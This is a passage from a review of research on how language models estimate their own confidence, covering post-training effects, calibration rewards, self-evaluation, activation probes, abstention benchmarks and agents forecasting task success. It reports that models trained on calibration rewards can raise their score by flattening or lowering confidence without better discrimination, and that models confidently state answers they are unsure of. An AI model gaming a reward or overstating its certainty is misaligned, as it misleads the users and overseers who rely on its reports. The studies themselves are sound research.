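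This was a quick experiment on a 2022 model, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

### Instruction tuning and the chat format

In a more detailed experiment, Zhu and colleagues followed one base model, LLaMA-7B, through instruction tuning, which is SFT on pairs of instructions and responses. They compared two datasets, sampled to the same size. Alpaca contains 52,000 pairs that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written tasks. The researchers took 11,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, updating either all the weights or only a small added LoRA adapter. They measured ECE on the same three tasks they had used for Pythia: ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages and the multiple-choice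 exam.

Instruction tuning generally raised expected calibration error (ECE), and full training on Alpaca raised it most. On the exam, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but its calibration then quickly worsened. With LoRA, further epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

Since SFT and pretraining use the same loss, the harm must come from the data and the amount of repetition. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the lack of variety in Alpaca, whose responses form tight clusters when mapped by meaning. The decline over epochs is also consistent with memorization, since a model that has seen a response several times can predict it with more confidence than it should have in a new one.

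They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses, and found no significant rise in ECE over three epochs. This is only weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because they used LoRA for this stage, which had limited the damage from SFT, and the model they started from was already miscalibrated. They also measured the effects of alignment with ECE, which can't show whether SFT had removed information or only raised confidence.

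Post-training also harms calibration in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on the exam. The post-trained versions were tested with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 0.131, and the template added another 0.027 to ECE. The effect varied greatly between models. Including the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smallest Gemma model.

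They next tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They put each of the four exam options into either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

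Part of the overconfidence therefore depends on the conversational format, and a user can reduce it without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's own. This lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. But three of the four options are always wrong, so a general drop in confidence would reduce ECE even if the model became no better at recognizing the right one. The lower ECE shows that the format inflates confidence. To show that the format also makes confidence less informative, researchers would need to measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right options from wrong ones.

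### Three objectives on the same data

Xie and colleagues report AUROC as well as ECE. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data for 1,600 steps each, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

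The tests covered seven benchmarks. When a task had a fixed set of labels, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the others. For open-ended answers, confidence was measured by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
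| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but their results are more mixed. Calibration error (ECE) fell after both. They attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's accuracy and its confidence even if its confidence stays the same. AUROC barely moved after GRPO and fell slightly after DPO. The largest fall was on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, from 0.773 to 0.629. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what GRPO would do to a calibrated model.

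The starting model's AUROC of 0.806 means that its confidences still carried plenty of information about errors after earlier reinforcement learning, but they were bunched near 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues showed the practical effect of this bunching with a system that looked up documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search from 25 to only 31 percent. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 percent, so an operator could choose almost any search rate.

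SFT may have added information as well as spreading out the scale, because the training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Unlike the instruction tuning in LLaMA-7B, it also used examples from the same tasks as the tests, and for open-ended tasks the model trained on its own correct solutions. When it trained on GSM8K's original solutions instead, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5 to 83.1 percent.

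### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A model that reasons step by step has a confidence at every token, and post-training changes it more at some positions than at others. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same math problems. The first was trained with SFT on correct solutions from a larger teacher model, the second with GRPO and a reward for right answers, and the third with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

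They measured confidence by how sharply the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates:

$$c_\ell = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_k} \log p(v \mid s_\ell),$$

where $s_\ell$ is the text so far and $V_k$ contains the $k$ most probable next tokens. If one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have very low probabilities and $c_\ell$ is large. The result isn't a probability of being right, so it can rank answers but has no ECE.

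The researchers first took this measure at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They tested how well it separated problems the model would solve, by majority vote over many attempts, from those it wouldn't. They then averaged confidence over each whole solution, kept the most confident 10 percent of solutions for each problem and took the majority vote among those. The figures are averages over four math benchmarks.

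| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions voting | Accuracy, most confident 10% voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.320, which means that the model was usually more confident on problems it would fail than on problems it would solve. Its confidence was still informative, because reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than any other model's. On MATH500, the largest of the four benchmarks, it would give 0.745. Reinforcement learning had reversed the relationship between confidence and success, but an operator would need test results to discover this and couldn't assume that it holds in other subjects.

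After reasoning, the GRPO model had the most useful confidence. On one competition benchmark, its confidence was nearly equal for correct and incorrect solutions at first, then separated once the model had settled on an approach. The distilled model's confidence was informative early on, but later became higher for incorrect solutions than for correct ones. The SFT model's confidence was slightly higher for correct solutions through most of their length. This made it useful for abandoning bad solutions partway through, but total confidence for finished solutions overlapped too much between correct and incorrect ones to help with voting.

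A single calibration score for a reasoning model can therefore mislead. Testing the GRPO model only before it reasoned would suggest that training had ruined its calibration, while testing only finished solutions would suggest the opposite.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If the reward counts only correct answers, nothing in it keeps a stated confidence honest. Developers can add a reward for calibration. One such method, RLCR, asks the model to state a confidence $c$ after its answer and uses the reward

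$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = p$. At that point it equals $p^2$, so the model also gains by making its answers more accurate. Without the first term, it could earn a perfect score by giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0.

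Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that confidence before reasoning and confidence after answering are different quantities that need different targets. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves such a question. Afterwards, it can judge the particular answer. Their reward is

$$R = z + f + \bigl[1 - (c_{\text{pre}} - \bar z)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (c_{\text{post}} - z)^2\bigr],$$

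where $f$ is 1 if the reply has the required format and $\bar z$ is the share of right answers among all the model's sampled answers to that question. They compared this with simpler rewards on math problems, using models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. For the models that state two confidences, they scored the second.

| Reward | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
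| None (starting checkpoint) | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Correctness and confidence before reasoning | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Correctness and confidence after answering (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

When models were rewarded only for correctness, the AUROC of their stated confidence fell to about chance. When only the confidence stated before reasoning was rewarded, the 30-billion-parameter model gave almost the same confidence every time, so its ECE was excellent but its AUROC was 0.508. CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both model sizes, although Finlay and colleagues used the test questions themselves to choose each method's best checkpoint. CALIBER worked less well on SimpleQA, where the models answered only about 5 percent of questions correctly and ECE was 0.296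 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that calibration rewards can make discrimination worse. As they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two related methods, the Brier score improved and ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

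An example shows how this can happen. A model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and it only ever states a confidence of 1.0 or 0.9. It says 1.0 for 70 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Training could change those confidences in two ways:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or 0.9 | 0.356 | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
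| 0.72 instead of 1.0, and 0.43 instead of 0.9 | 0.219 | 0 | 0.65 |

A model that states 0.6 for every answer gives no information about which are right, but its Brier score still improves by 0.116. Keeping its confidence higher on answers that are more likely to be right would improve the score by only another 0.021. Most of the available reward comes from lowering average confidence, so training can increase the reward even as the model gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

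The reward still favors the last row, but the model may never get there. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and fewer than 5 percent of the replies from the three models that Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled before training stated a confidence below 0.5. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the slope of the average reward $J$ with respect to that value's raw score $\eta_i$ is

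$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that value. A confidence that the model states once in 1,000 replies therefore gets only a thousandth of the push that its advantage in reward would otherwise earn.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of SFT before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's target confidence is the average of its score and the model's success rate on that question. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from those with correct answers.

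On math benchmarks, adding this stage before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. RLCR alone also ended with a higher AUROC than the original model's 0.719 on these benchmarks, despite the decline during training. Part of that decline may come from a changing mix of questions, because training keeps only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

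These methods also provide evidence on whether correctness-only training destroys a model's information about which of its answers are right. Wang, Luo and colleagues took a model that had finished such training and then trained only its confidence. Its AUROC on the math benchmarks rose from 0.732 to 0.811. The model could therefore still learn to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, though some of the information may have come from the new training, which used verdicts on the model's answers.

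Tests on subjects not covered in this training help show whether the model learned new information about its errors or only learned to express what it already knew. If it had only learned to express what it knew, its confidence should get better at separating right answers from wrong ones on other subjects too. With CalibSFT and RLCR together, AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.863 on math, but only from 0.657 to 0.713 on eight benchmarks of trivia, reading and general reasoning. Some of the improvement carries over, but much of it seems specific to the kind of problem the model trained on.

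## Judging its own answers and the extent of its knowledge

When training on verdicts makes a model's confidence more accurate, it is hard to tell whether the model had information about its errors before training. Kadavath and colleagues approached this problem in 2022 by testing whether base models could judge answers written by people, then their own answers, and finally whether they could predict from a question alone if they would answer it correctly.

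### Judging an answer

The first tests used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Each prompt listed the options by letter, and the probability the model gave each letter was taken as its confidence in that option. Calibration almost always improved as models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and it improved further when the prompt contained solved examples. It was worse when the models had to write out the text of an option instead of its letter.

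A model can do well on multiple-choice questions by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is right. To separate the two abilities, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Giving it 20 solved examples instead of five didn't help. But when the prompt proposed a single answer, either the right one or a random wrong one, and asked whether it was true or false, the same model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. Models may therefore have trouble with the "none of the above" option itself rather than with judging single answers.

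P(True) applies the same true-or-false format to the model's own answers. The model writes an answer, and a new prompt presents it as a proposed answer. The probability the model then assigns to "True" is its confidence. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), grade-school math (GSM8K), and short Python programs.

The models' own answers were harder for them to judge than answers written by people. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 0.5 for typical answers and was poorly calibrated, although in the 52-billion-parameter model it already separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding solved examples mostly improved calibration and did little for AUROC, which measures that separation. The models did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least on short-answer tasks, when the prompt also showed five answers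 the model had sampled for the same question and asked it to judge one of them. The samples show how much the model's answers vary, which is a clue to whether it knows the answer.

Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of each size. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers, although they also write more plausible mistakes. Answers from smaller models were always easier to judge. Keeping only answers with P(True) above 0.5 also raised accuracy more for larger models. The Brier score hides this trend on some tasks. For example, the small models got nearly every program wrong, so they could score well by rating everything false.

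### Predicting success from the question alone

For P(IK), the model estimates its chance of answering a question correctly before it sees any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. They gave the model a value head, a small output layer that turns the activations at the question's last token into one probability $p$, and trained it together with the rest of the model. Cross-entropy loss pushes $p$ towards 2/3, the model's success rate on this question. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but early experiments showed no major benefit.

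Trained this way, the largest model was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table gives its AUROC on trivia and on other tasks, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks listed. Neither training set included GSM8K.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
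| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over to every other task, though unevenly, and generally better in larger models. Calibration transferred much less well. The models were mostly underconfident on new tasks, and on the passages they gave every item a low value. Training on four tasks instead made the largest model overconfident on GSM8K.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the models had been trained only on bare questions. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18 percent when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78 percent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. On GSM8K, P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct hint and fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the models.

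A high success rate doesn't always reflect knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would succeed about 75 percent of the time by picking at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher.

### Separating self-knowledge from question difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures more than question difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Model A was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained both models to predict P(IK) on trivia, then selected test questions that only one of the two could answer.

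A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Question difficulty alone can't produce this pattern, because it would give both models a higher average on the same set. But each model had trained on its own record of successes and failures, so it could have learned which subjects it was strong in from that record, as an outsider with the same record could.

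A second experiment addressed this objection by swapping the records, much as Binder and colleagues later did for predictions of behavior. The researchers trained each model to predict its own successes and, separately, the other's. These are the AUROC scores:

| Model that makes the prediction | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

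Only B predicted itself better than the other model did. B may simply be the better predictor, so averaging over both models is fairer. On average, they scored 0.868 when predicting themselves and 0.855 when predicting each other, a difference of 0.013. Another model of similar ability could therefore have learned nearly everything that P(IK) captured. The comparison covers one pair of models on trivia, so it doesn't rule out a larger advantage for other models or tasks.

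### Recalling exactly as much as it learned

Knowing the answer to a question is also different from knowing how much one knows about a topic. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested whether models can do the latter using invented diaries. They generated between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight entries, and fine-tuned models on the entries as separate documents. A typical entry had a title such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and up to eight lines of random details. The models then had to recall all of a diarist's entries in order. An answer counted only if it reproduced every entry correctly and added none. Such strict scoring can make gradual progress look sudden.

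The models also trained on the task. For 90 percent of the diarists, the training data included the request and the full correct answer, and the researchers split the rest between validation and testing. The experiment therefore shows whether a model can learn to apply a recall procedure to new diarists, not whether it reports the extent of its knowledge unprompted. The researchers had first tried teaching the diaries and then the task, but the models forgot the diaries.

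Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, and large enough models recalled the right number, but the size needed varied by model family. Prato and colleagues tested OPT and Pythia, which like most current models only continue text, and Flan-T5, which has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. On the largest datasets, an OPT model with 125 million parameters did far better than a Pythia model with 160 million. Flan-T5 began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only on the two largest datasets. On a smaller dataset, with 8,000 diarists, it recalled a random number of entries at every model size.

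The amount of data therefore matters as well as model size. Adding diarists gives a model more to memorize but also more examples of the task. The smallest OPT model, with 7 million parameters, was most accurate with 4,000 diarists and did worse with more, probably because it had run out of capacity.

To find out why the model families differed, the researchers retrained a small model from each on 32,000 diarists, starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

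| Model | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 91.9% | 82.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 21.6% | 45.5% |
| Flan-T5 Small | 13.1% | 12.1% |

Flan-T5 Small scored about 12.5 percent, which is what a model would score if it remembered every entry but guessed the number of entries at random, since each number from one to eight was equally common. Flan-T5 models were nearly perfect when all of a diarist's entries appeared in one training document, so memory wasn't the obstacle. Pretraining made the task harder for the smallest Pythia model to learn. The thresholds therefore show how easily fine-tuning can teach the task to a particular set of weights, not the sizes at which pretraining produces the ability.

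The models also may not know how many entries they remember. The request never asks for a number, and a model can succeed by going from each entry to the next and recognizing when there are no more. OPT and Pythia models behaved consistently with this explanation. When the researchers began an answer with the second entry instead of the first, the models continued with the third and fourth as usual. Recognizing the last entry is a kind of knowledge about the extent of one's memory, but it is less than a model would need to say "I remember five entries".

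### Tracking consistency or correctness

A model that trains to predict its own accuracy can lower its loss in two ways. It can learn how well it does on particular topics, or it can estimate how strongly it favors one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, separated these in ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without reasoning first. Accuracy on a question was the probability the model gave to the right option. With $M$ options and probabilities $p_j$, the consistency of its answers was

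$$C = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j,$$

which is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always picks the same one. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its consistency is about 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. A confidence estimate that followed consistency would be high on this question, and one that followed accuracy would be near zero.

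Before fine-tuning, the percentages the models gave for their chance of success had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After fine-tuning, a linear probe on the network reached 0.73 on held-out topics. An unknown part of this improvement comes from using a probe instead of the models' stated percentages.

On held-out medical specialties, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the level of chance, even on the many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the held-out problems were easy multiplications that closely resembled the training problems, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their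 predictions again tracked consistency. The less an individual question resembled the training data, the more the predictions tracked consistency rather than accuracy.

The two signals also appeared in order during fine-tuning. On science and medicine, the correlation with consistency peaked early and stayed stable. The models learned how accurate they were on the training questions later, and this knowledge didn't extend to the held-out topics. On arithmetic, accuracy became the stronger signal almost immediately. This order applies to training on self-prediction and doesn't show when either signal appears in pretraining.

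Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking first-person metacognition because the model reads a property of its own state. They call accuracy tracking third-person because an observer could learn the model's accuracy from its track record. The distinction is useful, but the first-person signal may not give the model information that outsiders lack. On multiple-choice questions, anyone who can see the option probabilities can calculate consistency exactly from one run of the model. Predicting consistency from the question would save more work on open-ended questions, where an outsider would have to sample many replies.

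The researchers also checked whether the probe was just copying the output probabilities. When it read from halfway through the network, its scores still tracked how consistent the model's answers were, but mostly stopped tracking whether they were correct. The network therefore has information about how concentrated its answers will be well before the output, as Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration requires. But measuring consistency can't expose an error that the model repeats consistently, which is the kind an operator would most like a confidence score to catch.

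### Reading success from the activations

Yax and colleagues changed the network in order to read its confidence. A probe on an unmodified model gives better evidence of what the model had already represented. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last token of each trivia question. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly and those for questions it got wrong, giving $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The difference, $w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, is a direction in activation space, and the score of a new activation $h$ is its position along that direction:

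$$s(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-).$$

They compared this probe with the percentage the model stated and with an outside assessor, a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. Both the probe and the assessor learned from the model's record on trivia. The AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test questions | Probe | Outside assessor | Stated confidence |
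|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

For the other five models, the assessor did better than the probe on trivia but usually worse on other factual questions. Yax and colleagues found a similar split. An outsider can learn from a model's record which familiar questions it answers well, but information inside the network is more useful on unfamiliar topics. However, an assessor without a comparably knowledgeable network is a weak baseline. A probe on a different large model's activations would better test privileged access.

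The gap between the probe and the stated percentages suggests that models have information about their errors that they don't report. On trivia, Ministral 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance, while the probe reached 0.734. The probe had an advantage, since it learned from thousands of verdicts and the model was only prompted for its confidence. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, though some behavior suggests that it does. Several models occasionally replied "I don't know" without being told they could, and these questions scored even lower along the probe's direction than questions the models tried and got wrong. Larger models may also report more of this information. On simple arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence was more informative than the probe.

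The direction learned from trivia failed on GSM8K for every model, with AUROC between 0.499 and 0.601. Probes trained on math can do better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used competition problems with results from both students and models. Probes on a model's activations before it answered predicted how hard each problem was for students (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model itself would succeed (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the students' results did, so the activations contain some information specific to the model.

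That information became harder to extract when the model reasoned for longer, since a model that can work through difficulties is harder to predict from its initial processing of a problem. As the researchers raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on math rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76, but was much worse than the linear one at predicting success rates.

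Probes look strongest on programming problems, but their advantage depends on the baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe on the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.657 for prompt length, which is an easy baseline to beat. On problems from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues obtained 0.91 with a probe on a small coding model, but a classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.86.

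### When frontier models decline to answer

Outsiders can't probe closed commercial models, and developers seldom publish calibration error, so the best public evidence on these models comes from whether they decline questions they can't answer. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 difficult factual questions without access to tools. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining costs nothing. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of

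$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

so it should answer only when $p$ is above 0.5. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best net score was 4.8. Scores then rose quickly, and Artificial Analysis later listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

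Fable 5.1 answers 68 percent of the questions correctly, the most in the test, but it doesn't have the best net score. Its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22 percent wrong, so its hallucination rate is roughly 70 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 percent and its net score together imply that it gets about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, and gives no full answer to more than a third. When Carbon gives a full answer, it is right about 93 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for Fable.

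Google's models have changed mainly in how often they decline to answer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. The questions have changed since then, but a gain of about five points in accuracy can't explain a fall in the hallucination rate from 88 to 11 percent. Evidently, a model's knowledge and its ability to decline can improve at very different rates.

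A model can lower its hallucination rate just by requiring more confidence before it answers, so more abstention doesn't by itself mean better self-knowledge. On the first version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1 percent. The net score is harder to inflate by abstaining, because a model that declines every question gets zero, but it also depends on how much the model knows. To measure how well models distinguish questions they can answer from those they can't, testers would have to make them answer the questions they declined and check how many they got right.

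Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, giving more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The newer model seems to require less confidence before it answers, with little change in how well it separates questions it can answer from those it can't. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

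## Predicting success at a task before trying it

Predicting success at a long task is harder than estimating P(IK), the chance of answering a question correctly. An agent, a model that works in steps by calling tools such as a command line, may need dozens of actions to fix one bug. At the start it has no answer to judge, so it has to estimate how often it will make mistakes and whether it will notice and correct them.

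A small error in a model's estimate of its reliability at each step can produce a large error in its forecast for a long task. Suppose a task takes 70 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability $s$, independently of the others. Its chance of success is $s^{70}$. If $s$ is 0.98, that chance is 24 percent, but a model that estimates $s$ at 0.99 will forecast 49 percent. One mistake is less likely to ruin a real task because agents can run tests and fix their errors, but then the forecast also depends on how good the agent is at catching them.

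### How a higher success rate can look like self-knowledge

Studies of these forecasts usually report overconfidence, the average forecast minus the actual success rate. Overconfidence can fall while self-knowledge stays the same. For example, if every version of a model forecasts an 80 percent chance of success on every task, overconfidence falls from 40 to 5 percentage points between an early version that completes 40 percent of tasks and a later one that completes 75 percent.

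| Measure | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for every task | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate | 40% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 40 points | 5 points |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The later version makes exactly the same forecasts as the earlier one and still can't predict which tasks it will fail. It looks far better calibrated only because its success rate has moved closer to its fixed forecast of 80 percent. If the rate rose to 95 percent, the model would be underconfident by 15 points. On a harder benchmark, the rate could fall back to 40 percent, and the model would again look badly overconfident.

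AUROC doesn't reward a model for giving every task the same chance of success, but it depends on which tasks the model still fails. A weak model may fail mostly on tasks that look hard, while a stronger one fails on tasks with hidden traps, which are harder to spot in advance. A flat AUROC across model generations could therefore hide some progress in self-knowledge.

### Forecasts for single coding tasks

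In the first of their three experiments, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench in one attempt. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. Separately, each model attempted every task. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

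Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. The researchers ordered the models in each family by their average score on four capability benchmarks. Neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed a trend in the Llama and GPT families, but in the Claude family overconfidence fell with each more capable model and AUROC tended to rise.

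The fall in overconfidence could come from the models solving more tasks, as with the constant forecaster. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence that Claude models had become better at predicting their own success. But most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so part of the trend may be Claude catching up to those models.

### Decisions when failure is costly

The second experiment tested whether models act on their forecasts and learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered each model 512 different sequences of nine programming contracts. The model earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, it stated its chance of success, and it could see its earlier attempts and their results.

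Half of the contracts, on average, were for tasks the model could solve. If it accepted a share $a_+$ of those and a share $a_-$ of the rest, its average profit per contract was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_+ - a_-).$$

Accepting everything and declining everything both earn nothing, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but its acceptance rate barely changed and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts.

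A model can profit this way by making better use of its existing confidence estimates, without learning anything new about which tasks it can do. Suppose it states 90 percent confidence on 80 percent of the solvable tasks and half of the unsolvable ones, and 70 percent confidence on all the others. If it accepts any contract where its confidence is above 50 percent, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If it raises that threshold to 80 percent after a few failures, its average profit rises to ½(0.8 − 0.5), or 15 cents.

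All the models stayed overconfident, and their average forecasts were above 50 percent even after they had failed about half the time. Some models didn't adjust even though the instructions stated that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

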